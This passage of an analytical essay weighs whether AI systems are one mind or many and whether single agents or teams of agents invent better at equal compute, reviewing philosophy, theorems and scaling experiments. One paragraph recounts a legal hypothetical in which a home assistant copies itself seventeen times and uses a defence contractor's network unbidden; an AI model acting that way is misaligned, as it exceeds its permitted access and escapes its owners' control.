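Derex and Boyd in effect tested the effect of separate records, and only their divided groups found both key ingredients. Moser and Smaldino then found that division also helped simulated agents who all followed the same rules. For that task, a machine needs several separate records but only one way of thinking, which is much less than a population. Extra records would not be enough for a problem that requires an idea only one mind in fifty would have.

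### Four tests and five cases

Whether a system counts as one mind depends on what its parts have in common. Four tests pick out different things:

- **Shared weights.** The weights are the numbers in a model's file, which determine how it responds to a text. Do all the parts use the same ones?
- **Shared memory.** Can each part use what the others have learned?
- **A single chooser.** Does one part of the system decide which results to keep and what to try next?
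- **A single set of goals.** Are all the parts working for the same ends?

The table applies them to five cases. The "descendants" in the third case start as copies of one model, and each then receives its own further training.

| Case | Shared weights | Shared memory | Single chooser | Single set of goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand isolated instances of one model | Yes | No | No | Yes, if they have the same task |
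| The same instances with a common notebook | Yes | Partly | No | Yes, if they have the same task |
| A thousand separately trained descendants | No | No | No | Not necessarily |
| One chain of reasoning in which several voices argue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A human firm | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |

Some of these verdicts depend on details. A person might pick the best result from the isolated instances, but that person would be outside the system. A firm has no weights, and the nearest equivalent is its employees' brains, which developed separately. Its files and routines preserve some of what the employees learn, and its managers choose among their proposals, but the employees also have their own ambitions.

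Only the chain of reasoning passes every test. The isolated instances have the same weights but no chooser, and the firm gets nearly opposite results because it has a chooser and no common weights. Calling the firm one mind because its managers decide, and the instances one mind because they run the same model, applies two different standards.

There is no agreed standard for AI systems either. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six ways to frame an AI's self: as weights, an instance, a collective, a lineage, a character, or a system in its surroundings. The thousand isolated instances are one self if the self is the weights, but a thousand selves if it is the instance. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that counting basic computations instead of individuals avoids such questions of identity.

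### What instances of a model share

Philosophers have asked what the individual is in a language model because anyone who suspects there are beliefs or interests in one needs to know whose they are. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. He rejects the model itself, partly because it does not change during a conversation and behaves very differently across conversations. He also rejects the hardware, since a conversation can move between machines. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* illustrates his view with an online shopping cart, which is real and keeps its contents even though computers around the world implement it.

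Chalmers calls this entity a thread, and he allows it to continue when a different model takes over the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin instead prefer what they call the virtual instance, one model running one conversation, because a change of model replaces the internal states that connect one step to the next. In their example, a model had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and researchers found that it had already planned to use "rabbit" before it began the line. If another model took over after the first two words, it would receive those words but not the plan, and might finish with "habit" instead.

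Jonathan Birch rejects both views. He argues that only the text and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation with the next, and that this is too little to make a lasting individual. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored numbers carry much more than the text does, including plans such as the rhyme. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on mechanical matters and leaves out experience. But the mechanical matters are the important ones for invention, because they determine what one instance can learn from another.

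A shared notebook passes on results but leaves out any plan that an instance never wrote down. If it contained every instance's full working, and all the instances read the whole of it, little would be lost. But instances of one model form almost exactly the same internal states when they read the same text. The thousand instances would then be near-duplicates, and their next attempts would differ mainly by chance. Separately trained descendants would form different states from the same pages, so they should lose less of their variety by sharing everything.

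Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously two views based on personas, the stable characters that a model can adopt. On the first, a mind is a stretch of a single conversation in which the model keeps the same persona. On the second, all stretches in which the same model has the same persona belong to one mind, even across conversations. The second view counts a thousand isolated instances of a model with the same helpful persona as one mind, while the virtual-instance view counts them as a thousand. Beckmann and Butlin accept that there may be no single correct answer.

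If we count personas, giving each instance a different role multiplies the minds without any new training, but it is less clear that this multiplies their ideas. In work that Beckmann and Butlin describe, Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded the average internal activity for each role. In Gemma 2 27B, four independent directions in that activity accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles. In the other two models, it took eight and nineteen. So the roles seem to be mostly combinations of a few patterns of activity, though Lu and colleagues did not measure how many different solutions the roles would find.

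Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, distinguish three sources of variety among AI agents: random word choice, the perspective their instructions give them, and their constitution, meaning their training data or design. Only the third requires different weights. They argue that a model that lacks information about some chemical interaction will generally still lack it when told to criticize its own work. Similarly, they don't count the "experts" inside many current models as a real group, because developers train those experts together to reduce a single measure of error.

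This argument is persuasive about missing knowledge but weaker about reasoning errors, which a model may well notice when it checks its work. Singer and Garzino Demo themselves say that agents with different instructions can have some of the benefits of a diverse group while sharing one underlying model. Different weights also don't guarantee independence. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, different models tended to make similar errors, and descendants of one model would presumably be even more alike.

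### Who chooses, and for what purpose

A single decision-maker can end a line of research for everyone. For decades doctors disagreed about whether excess acid or bacteria caused stomach ulcers. In 1954 an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on their role in ulcers nearly stopped. According to Singer and Garzino Demo, small groups of dissenters kept the idea alive until it led to decisive evidence, which Marshall and Warren published in 1984. Someone who controlled all the research money in 1954 and followed the best evidence might well have ended the dissenters' work.

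A chooser with a better rule could have kept them open. AlphaEvolve's database has such a rule, which keeps the best candidate of each kind. But a rule can protect only the kinds of candidate its designers thought to distinguish, and a single chooser's mistakes affect every line of work at once. An engineer whose firm rejects her idea can take it to a competitor, but a line of work rejected inside a program can continue only if the programmers have provided a way.

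Lawyers have a good reason to use goals as their test. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the new arrangement has been using a defence contractor's network. The law then has to decide whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or many. Arbel and colleagues want it to pick out lasting entities with coherent goals, because a penalty deters an agent only if it interferes with what that agent is trying to achieve.

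The proposed solution is a company that people own but AIs run. These AIs would need the company's money and computing power for their own goals, so they would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Badly organised companies would tend to fail, and those that survived would behave as single agents.

The same system could count differently for invention, because eighteen copies with one goal may be one defendant but still make eighteen separate searches. Goals affect invention indirectly, by influencing what the parts reveal to one another and how hard they look for one another's mistakes. Levy (2016), in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, observes that people are biased towards their own hypotheses and good at finding fault with their rivals'. Two rivals therefore examine both theories thoroughly between them, even though neither assesses his own well.

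That makes disagreement about goals useful, and an AI with a single goal would have to produce it artificially, by assigning some of its parts to defend each hypothesis. Levy suspects that designers who remove human biases from AI may sometimes remove something useful. But it is easier to tell one instance to attack another's theory than to get a human scientist to attack her own. The instance doesn't have to want to win, as long as it searches as hard as someone who did.

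For innovation, then, weights and memory matter most. Shared weights limit what the system can think of, and how its searches share memory determines whether their attempts can combine or only repeat one another. A single chooser does harm when it ends lines of work too soon. A single set of goals does the least harm, since one mind can assign opposing tasks to different searches.

### Several voices in one chain of reasoning

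A single chain of reasoning passes all four tests, yet it may still do some of the work of a group. The main evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), by Kim, Lai and colleagues, including Evans and Agüera y Arcas. They gave 8,262 problems to the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B and to ordinary models built from the same base models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the models' reasoning and counted four signs of conversation: questions with answers, changes of viewpoint, clashes between viewpoints, and reconciliations.

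On the same problems, and after adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 34.5 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to contain questions with answers, and 21.3 points more likely to contain a change of viewpoint. The judging model also divided the reasoning into voices with different personalities and expertise. When the task was to rewrite a sentence, it found seven voices in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, including one that objected to changes of meaning, but only one voice in its counterpart's.

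Kim and colleagues tested the judge on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of how many people were speaking correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. It assigned words to the right speaker 82 per cent of the time when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. So the judge can tell people apart fairly well, but this does not show that a model's working contains separate thinkers, since a person checking her own work also asks herself questions and changes her mind.

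To test whether conversation improves reasoning, the researchers altered a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found an internal feature that is active when a speaker expresses surprise, as with "Oh!". Strengthening it while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and pushing it in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational feature also helped, by about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a random non-conversational feature.

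The stronger feature produced more signs of conversation, but it also led the model to check its results about 5.8 more times per puzzle. Some of the gain therefore probably came from checking, which one careful thinker can do alone. Kim and colleagues attribute part of the effect to checking and similar habits and a larger part directly to the feature, though that division depends on the assumptions of their statistical model.

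They also trained a small model by rewarding only correct and properly formatted answers, and its reasoning still became more conversational. Models that had first studied written dialogues learned faster than models that had studied monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps of training, one kind of model solved about 38 per cent of the puzzles if it had studied dialogues and 28 per cent if it had studied monologues. For another kind, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 per cent. However, a model of the first kind that had studied neither eventually caught up with the one that had studied dialogues.

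None of these experiments compared one chain of reasoning with several separate instances using the same amount of computation, or measured whether the voices make independent mistakes. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the reasoning is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind's simulation of such a discussion.

If the voices are separate learners, the findings suggest that dividing a given amount of reasoning among more learners improves it, which counts against the nothing-but-compute version of the reduction claim. If they are parts of one learner, the findings suggest that one learner can supply its own disagreement, which supports the equal-compute version. The four tests favour counting them as one learner. Each voice can see everything the others have written, so none can develop a weaker line of work in isolation the way the pairs in Derex and Boyd's experiment did.

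### Whether the next growth in intelligence will be social

Evans and colleagues go much further and argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social units, not from better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let each generation build on the last, and writing and law stored knowledge in institutions. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents, which will copy themselves, divide up tasks and recombine the results.

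The historical pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Our ancestors could not enlarge their brains at will or copy one another's memories, so better cooperation was one of the few ways they could become more capable quickly. AI developers can build larger models as well as larger groups. An agent that copies itself, assigns tasks to the copies and chooses among their results also has much in common with one mind, since the copies share its weights and purpose. Some of the societies that Evans and colleagues foresee may therefore be single minds by most of the four tests.

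The network scientist Petter Holme admires their research but finds the argument hollow. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, he objects that groups can also make people more stupid, and cites the diminishing returns of academic science. He suggests that humanity may have reached its present knowledge because collective intelligence outweighed collective stupidity, and that the two may now balance. AI agents that learn from this knowledge might then get no further than people have. Holme does not claim to know whether this is true, and he would prefer to stop arguing from human society, since AI may soon develop in ways that make the comparison useless.

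He also distrusts promises of breakthroughs from people who stand to gain from them. The essay's three authors all list a Google research team among their affiliations. His objection is a good reason not to assume that more agents means more intelligence, but it isn't a reason to favour one mind over many, because a single mind can also get stuck.

Levy wrote his paper before modern language models existed, and used culture to argue that people have less to fear from AI than many think. In 1846 the ice trapped two well-equipped British ships at King William Island in the Arctic, and everyone on the expedition died. About fifty years later, Roald Amundsen spent two winters there and survived because the Netsilik Inuit taught him many of the skills he needed. Levy concludes that intelligence alone did not make humans successful, so an AI with great processing power but no culture would probably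 not outcompete us.

The example shows how much an individual depends on inherited knowledge, but it does not separate culture from search. The Inuit techniques stored what many generations had learned by trying, while the sailors had only a few years and could not survive their failures. A defender of the reduction claim would say that the sailors had too little search and no record of enough of it. Levy admits that machines might succeed by a different route from ours, just as people can outcompete birds without learning to fly.

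Present AI systems also have a good deal of human culture, because they learn from what people have written. Levy anticipated an AI that could read all our books, but argued that in a changing world it would also have to keep adding to what it had read, and that some practical skills may be impossible to learn from text. He still sees no reason in principle why AIs could not develop their own cumulative culture, perhaps a better one than ours.

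His remaining hope is that AIs would value people for their different ways of thinking. He concedes that AIs might simulate this diversity, but suggests that using the diversity that already exists may be more efficient. The simulation argument doesn't answer this, because it shows only that a machine could run a varied population, not whether doing so would be worth the resources.

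## One agent against several at equal compute

Comparing one agent with several at equal compute can test whether a varied population is worth the compute it uses. An agent here is an instance of a model working through a task, often with tools such as web search. Researchers have run many such tests in the last few years, mostly on question answering, office work and programming. Theorists have also tried to settle the question by proof, and there is a theorem supporting each side.

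### Why a message cannot hold more than its source

Tran and Kiela (2026) give the theorem in favour of one agent in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They compare an agent that has the whole context (the question, any documents and all the working so far) with agents that see only messages about it. Agents compute these messages from the context, and by the data processing inequality, processing data can never increase the information they contain about something else.

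Suppose a question has four possible answers, Barcelona, Naples, Prague and Vienna, all equally likely at first, and a document in one agent's context settles which is right. The document supplies two bits of information, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to pick one city out of four. The agent tells a colleague only that the city is on the coast, which carries one bit. The colleague's best guess is now right half the time, and thinking longer about the message won't recover the other bit. A better message could pass on both bits, but no message could give the colleague more information about the answer than the document does.

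In symbols, if Y is the right answer, C the context and M the messages,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The consequence for accuracy is easy to see. Whatever method the colleague uses to turn messages into answers, the agent with the full context could write the same messages to itself and use the same method. Its lowest achievable error rate therefore can't be higher than the team's.

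Ao and colleagues prove a version of this for decisions, which *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) describes. It compares a network of agents, each with its own decision rule, with a central decision maker who has all the network's information and weighs it perfectly. Unless new signals arrive from outside, the central decision maker does at least as well as the network. Under one standard way of scoring predictions, the network's loss equals the information about the answer that is in the full record but not in the messages, which is one bit in the cities example.

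Both theorems assume that the single agent knows everything the team knows, which matters when the evidence starts out divided. Suppose three agents have each tossed a coin, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Any two agents who pool their results still have no idea of the answer, while all three together know it for certain. The three have to communicate to find the answer, but a single agent that had seen all three coins would not. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) uses an equivalent example in *PACE*.

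### An ideal reader

The proofs also assume that the single agent makes full use of all the information it has, which Tran and Kiela call "perfect context utilization". A real agent may overlook a relevant fact in a long text, or find it but not have time to work out what follows from it.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi makes the point that a theorem about information doesn't determine which of two limited reasoners will do better with the same number of tokens. For example, the number 8,051 contains complete information about its prime factors, in the sense of information theory, so the hint "try 83" adds none. Yet a person with one minute to find the factors does far better with the hint. Communication and solitary thought are both ways to use computation, so only experiments can show which works better for the same amount.

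This weakens the theorem as support for the reduction claim, because much invention, like factoring, consists of working out what follows from things already known. The first person to combine an existing hull with an existing sail needed no new facts. An ideal reasoner would immediately see every consequence of what it knew, so it would never need colleagues to point one out. For real minds, the theorem leaves open whether one agent or several would find more of those consequences with the same search compute.

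### Gains that grow with the length of a task

Tang and colleagues, whose work Anchan and Sen also describe, prove a theorem that seems to favour teams. A task has d steps, and an agent has to get every one right. If it succeeds at each step with probability σ, it completes the task with probability σ^d. In the team version, N agents try each step independently, and a selector picks a correct answer with probability r whenever at least one agent has found it. The team then completes the task with probability

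[r(1 − (1 − σ)^N)]^d.

For example, suppose σ is 0.9 and a team has three agents and a selector that is right 98 per cent of the time. One agent completes a ten-step task 35 per cent of the time, and the team completes it 81 per cent of the time. For a fifty-step task, the success rates are 0.5 per cent for one agent and 35 per cent for the team. The team is therefore 2.3 times as likely as one agent to complete the ten-step task and 67 times as likely to complete the fifty-step task. This ratio grows without limit as tasks get longer.

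But the team makes three attempts at each step, while the single agent makes one. With the same budget, one agent could try each step three times and select among its own answers, and the same formula would apply. The theorem therefore proves the value of repeated attempts, whether one agent makes them or several. It also assumes that the attempts fail independently. If the three agents succeed or fail together on half of all steps, a correlation of 0.5 between attempts, the team's chance of completing fifty steps drops from 35 per cent to about 3 per cent.

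Several agents may be worth using for their speed even when they save no computation. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) proves that on some tasks several agents can reach the answer in fewer successive steps than one, but only if they communicate more as the task grows. On other tasks, even unlimited communication does not reduce the number of steps.

### Long contexts and lossy handoffs

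Anchan and Sen trace the conflict between the theorems to their different assumptions. The proofs for one agent assume that it is as accurate with a hundred pages of context as with one. The proof for teams assumes that extra attempts are independent and use none of the compute budget. In Anchan and Sen's model, a longer context makes every step less reliable. A fresh agent avoids that problem but has to start from a summary, and whatever the summary omits or garbles is the handoff loss. Extra attempts use up budget, and they help only to the extent that the agents don't fail together.

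Their running example is a ledger, a list of transactions that an agent works through one at a time to keep a running balance. They measure the unreliability of a step by g = −ln(1 − ε), where ε is the chance that it fails. For small ε the two are nearly equal, and g has the convenience that it adds up over successive steps. Suppose g rises by λ for each token of context, each transaction adds k tokens, a summary takes s tokens, and a handoff costs h in the same units as g. At step t, an agent that has done all the work so far carries k(t − 1) − s more tokens than a fresh agent with a summary. Adding up the resulting cost over L steps and subtracting L − 1 handoffs gives

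advantage of fresh agents = (L − 1)(½λkL − λs − h).

Fresh agents that handle one transaction each therefore do better than a single agent when L is greater than 2(h + λs)/(λk). Anchan and Sen illustrate this with λ = 0.000005, k = 400, s = 300 and h = 0.02, which gives 21.5, so one agent should handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions and a chain of agents should handle longer ones. If λ is zero, meaning a long context does no harm, the chain does worse at every length, as Tran and Kiela's argument implies. Handing off after every transaction is also wasteful. For a long ledger with these numbers, each agent should handle √(2h/(λk)) transactions, or between four and five, before handing off.

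Suppose one agent fails 16 per cent of the time and would still fail 8 per cent of the time however long it thought. Instead of letting it think longer, we could use the extra compute to generate separate answers and take a vote. A vote among many answers fails only when most of them fail together. In Anchan and Sen's example, voting beats longer thinking only when the correlation between failures is below about 0.5.

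### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen then ran the comparison on artificial ledgers that started with a balance of 50,000. Some transactions released an earlier hold or reversed an earlier payment and identified it only by a reference, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or notes. One system worked in a single long conversation. The other started a fresh instance after every five transactions and gave it a note from the previous instance, listing the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions. Both used gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model.

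Single agents made far more mistakes in long contexts, getting 2.7 per cent of steps wrong when the context was under 2,000 tokens and 71 per cent when it was over 36,000. To measure the loss from handoffs, Anchan and Sen had an agent do twelve transactions and then ran the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once with a fresh instance working from a note. The fresh instances made fewer mistakes, 2.0 per cent against 5.2, because the short context helped them more than the note's omissions hurt them. After allowing for that benefit, each handoff reduced the chance of success by about 3.5 per cent, though the uncertainty is large enough that the true loss could be zero.

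From these measurements they calculated that the chain should overtake the single agent at a depth of 10 transactions, with a plausible range of 6 to 27. The table compares predictions and results for 100 ledgers at each length. A ledger counts as a success if every transaction is right, leaving out fees, and every note carries the balance forward correctly.

| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Chain, predicted | Chain, observed |
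|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The predictions are good, but the single agent's are weaker evidence than they appear because they used error rates from the same runs. The chain's prediction is a better test because it used no results from the chain. The runs did not test the crossing, since all three lengths were above 10, where the single agent was not expected to win. The results are therefore compatible with the chain winning at every length.

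The compute was also not exactly equal. Both systems had the same allowance for each transaction, but the chain's notes were extra. At 20 transactions the chain generated twice as many tokens as the single agent, and at 100 it generated about the same number, roughly 10,000 per ledger. Reading also uses compute, and the single agent read more because it reread its growing conversation at every step. At 100 transactions it read about 2 million tokens per ledger, compared with 200,000 for the chain.

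More important for the reduction claim, the chain did not need a second mind. Its instances had the same weights and worked one after another, so a single agent that wrote itself a note every five transactions and then cleared its context would be the same system. Anchan and Sen make the same point about tasks with several branches, where they call the second agent "incidental". The experiment is evidence of a disadvantage for a solitary inventor who keeps everything in view at once, but not for one who keeps good notes and reads little else. A long project then has handoff losses whether the work passes to a colleague or to the inventor's later self.

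How much is lost in handoffs depends on the work. Anchan and Sen cite Meyerson and colleagues, who had language models solve a million-step Tower of Hanoi puzzle without an error. Fresh agents voted on each step and passed on the exact position of every disk, so the handoffs lost almost nothing. Over a million steps, even one handoff failure in 10,000 would have made success practically impossible. An inventor probably couldn't write down a half-formed idea as completely as the agents recorded the disks.

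### Question answering with a fixed budget

Tran and Kiela tested their prediction on questions that require several facts in succession, using two sets of questions and four models. They gave a single agent and each team the same cap on thinking tokens, which a model writes before its final answer. The teams followed five designs, including a chain of agents that each took one step, a debate, and a judge choosing among separate answers. The table gives the average accuracy of three of these designs over all models and questions.

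| Cap on thinking tokens | One agent | Chain | Debate | Separate answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela set aside the results at 100 tokens because the models barely reasoned. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent was clearly ahead of the teams. At 10,000, it still beat the chain, but the debate and the judged answers had almost caught up. This suggests that much of the teams' trouble at smaller budgets came from splitting too few tokens among several agents.

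The agents did not have to use the whole budget. One of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote about half as many thinking tokens working alone as the chain did under the same cap. This strengthens the case for the single agent, because it outperformed the chain while using fewer tokens.

The theorem's premise also mattered in practice. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30 per cent of the tokens in the context with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead, but at 70 per cent the chain did clearly better. Irrelevant sentences did not have this effect. Breaking the work into steps seems to help more when an agent can't easily tell good information from bad than when it just has more to read.

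In their breakdown of errors on 1,175 of the harder questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 33 per cent of the time alone and 29 per cent as a chain of agents. But the chain considered about twice as many people, places and things, and it found 72 answers that the single agent missed, so at least one of the two was right on 39 per cent of the questions. An inventor who could test both proposals would benefit from that higher figure, whereas an exam counts only the answer submitted. A second run by the single agent might have added as many correct answers, so this doesn't establish an advantage for teams. It does show that a team with a lower average score can still contribute usefully to a search.

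### More conversation or more answers

Many reports of successful teams of agents compare the team with a single agent that answers once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a stricter rule, under which a team's win counts only if its rival used at least as much computation, and a team's loss counts if the rival used no more than the team did.

Results by Choi and colleagues, which he reanalyses, show why this is necessary. Over 14 combinations of models and tests, a single agent's answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time, and a debate among five agents was right 71.5 per cent of the time. But a simple vote among the five agents' first answers, given before they heard from one another, was right 74.7 per cent of the time. The vote also used less compute, since the debate included those five answers and then continued. The apparent gain from debate came from having five answers, and the discussion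 that followed reduced it.

Even five answers are too few for a fair comparison. In a debate with K agents and T rounds, where everyone reads the others' latest messages, the cost equals that of

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers, where r is the share of an answer's total tokens that the model writes rather than reads. For five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, this comes to 20. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies and found 123 cases in which a team had beaten a single answer and a comparison with repeated answers was available. In 53 of them the advantage disappeared.

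A vote among separate answers is hard to place in the dispute over one mind and many, since it could be one mind that tries five times or five instances that never communicate. But it fits the reduction claim's first premise well, because the improvement came from the number of attempts. It does not support using a single long train of thought, where early mistakes could not be corrected by a vote.

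Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a simple account of how debate can make agents less accurate. Suppose each round corrects a mistaken agent with probability 0.3 and misleads a correct one with probability 0.1. Accuracy then moves towards 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75 per cent, wherever it starts, so debate helps agents who are right 60 per cent of the time but harms those who are right 90 per cent of the time. Real agents are presumably more easily swayed by a large majority than by one dissenter, which this calculation ignores.

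*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in teams whose agents all ran on one model, performance first rose with the number of agents and then fell, while token use grew with the square of that number. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) argues that adding agents helps only to the extent that they bring different ways of reaching the answer, so a varied team can outperform a larger uniform one while making fewer model calls.

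### A threshold for teamwork

A group at Google and MIT ran the broadest of these experiments. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 260 configurations of nine models, six kinds of task, and five arrangements, one with a single agent and four with teams. Its preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), gives the results for each kind of task. The table shows changes relative to the single agent's score.

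| Task | One agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

On average, teams made almost no difference (−0.3 per cent). They did well at financial analysis because one agent could read company filings while others followed the news and studied operations. In Minecraft, making an object might take three actions in a fixed order. A team split these among three agents, who used their compute budget telling one another what they could all already see.

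Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents rarely helped once a single agent succeeded at more than about 45 per cent of a task. This rule was correct for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task (94 per cent) in software repair and command-line work. In the published version, they call it a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

That caution is justified. The statistical term for the threshold measures how the value of extra agents falls as the single agent's score rises. In the preprint, this term was no longer statistically significant after Kim and colleagues accounted for having only six kinds of task. They also used just 20 problems per configuration in software repair and command-line work. With so few problems, a lucky run by the single agent raises its score and makes the team look worse by comparison, which can create the appearance of a threshold.

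It is also unclear how equal the compute was. Kim and colleagues say that they matched the total budgets, but the teams took between 58 and 515 per cent more turns than the single agent. The most elaborate team design achieved only a fifth as many successes per thousand tokens as the single agent, although its overall success rate was nearly the same. This would be impossible if they had used the same number of tokens. If the teams used more, their defeats in Minecraft are stronger evidence against teams, but part of their success in finance may have come from the extra computation.

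*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested the threshold on customer-service agents working under a written policy. The single agent was better at every level of ability and much cheaper, even where the rule predicts that a team should help. Customers reveal what is wrong a little at a time, so the agents can't divide up the work in advance. But only two of the configurations were clearly below the 45 per cent threshold. The team's planner also had no description of the tools that the other agent was supposed to use, and only a quarter of the planner's orders to change a record went through as issued, so a better-designed team might have done better.

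Design can matter more than the number of agents. In an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues that Anchan and Sen discuss, one task required agents to follow several investors' transactions through long tables of prices. Repeated answers by GPT-5 scored 57.0. When an expert divided the work so that each investor had separate agents, the score rose to 96.5 for about 16 per cent more money. Automatically designed teams gained at most 6.6 points on the same task at two to five times the cost. Dividing the work does little for agents that can't do the individual parts. The older GPT-4o rose only from 22.1 to 22.6 with the expert's design.

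### From tests to invention

These experiments are good evidence about the overhead of communication. On short tasks with one correct answer, several copies of a model that talk to one another seldom beat a single copy with the same total compute, unless the task divides naturally or the context becomes too long to use well. This supports the equal-compute version of the reduction claim for such tasks. The gains in finance and on the investors' transactions and the losses in Minecraft still count against the nothing-but-compute version, because the way the work was divided changed the result.

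Invention differs from these tasks in ways that could favour either a single agent or a team. Single agents have so far had a success rate of zero on any unsolved problem, well below 45 per cent, so Kim and colleagues' rule, taken literally, would mean using a team for all such problems. But the rule comes from tasks that single agents could often do, and GPT-4o's results suggest that teamwork also doesn't help below some level of competence.

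The teams also represented a human population poorly. Most consisted of one model in several roles, so they had little of the variety that might make a team worthwhile. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research, with inconclusive results. Mixed teams under a leader scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the stronger model, while mixed teams of equals scored 2 points above. We can infer little from either result about agents with really different training, or about problems that need an idea most of them would never have.

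A closer test would use an open problem with an automatic score, such as finding faster algorithms, and run long enough for later results to build on earlier ones. It would compare one agent that keeps notes, several instances that share everything, and several that communicate only occasionally. Each setup would get the same total number of tokens, including those for notes, messages and rereading. The experimenters would need to record scores throughout, because the ranking can change over time. In Derex and Boyd's experiment, the fully connected groups led at first but were later overtaken.

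## What more computation cannot replace

Comparing one mind with many at equal compute makes sense if a problem needs only thinking. But some discoveries also depend on events in the world, and some require many steps in a fixed order. Two systems with the same total computation may therefore differ greatly in what they can observe and how soon they finish.

### Go, where a program can generate its own evidence

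Outside information is information that thinking cannot produce, so it must come from experiment, observation or events. The board game Go requires almost none. Players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to enclose more of the board than the other. Because the rules are fully known, a program can play against itself and work out who won each game.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes such a program, AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and trained without any human games. At each turn, a neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, and a search used these estimates to explore continuations. The search usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. The researchers therefore trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of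 each game, which improved the next round of searches.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days. It then won all 100 games against the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind (2017) described this as accumulating thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days.

The researchers also trained a second network of the same design on human games. It was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. AlphaGo Zero also didn't need a varied league of opponents like AlphaStar's, since it improved smoothly by playing against itself. In Go, then, a single learner with enough computation could do without a population's culture, as the reduction claim predicts.

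Human play changed less than this might suggest. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. AlphaGo Zero played that many games in under two hours. Beheim classified each game by its first two moves, which strongly influence the moves that follow. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, soon after the new programs appeared, but the rate of change then fell back to its earlier level. The main families of openings were still those that players had established in the twentieth century.

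Beheim concludes that people and programs had converged on similar openings. The older families of openings are independent evidence of this because people developed them first, but recent agreement isn't, because players now study with these programs. Human players apparently found good first moves with far less search than the programs. But the first two moves are a small part of a game, and people still have practically no chance of beating the best programs.

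He also found that openings were most varied when a moderate number of players were spread across many small communities. They were least varied when the player population was largest and organised into a few big communities. This fits the experiments in which separated groups explored more than connected ones, although rules, politics and technology also changed over those centuries.

### Cassava, where bodies supplied the evidence

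The forum essay *Limits to Learning* warns against generalising from Go, because self-play gave AlphaGo Zero practically unlimited data and most of the world offers nothing similar. Cassava is a good contrast. Hundreds of millions of people eat its roots, but many varieties contain compounds that release cyanide. According to *Cyanide Content of Cassava Food Products Available in Australia*, high doses cause vomiting, dizziness and death, and long exposure can damage the nervous system. Indigenous peoples of the Amazon developed ways to make the roots safe.

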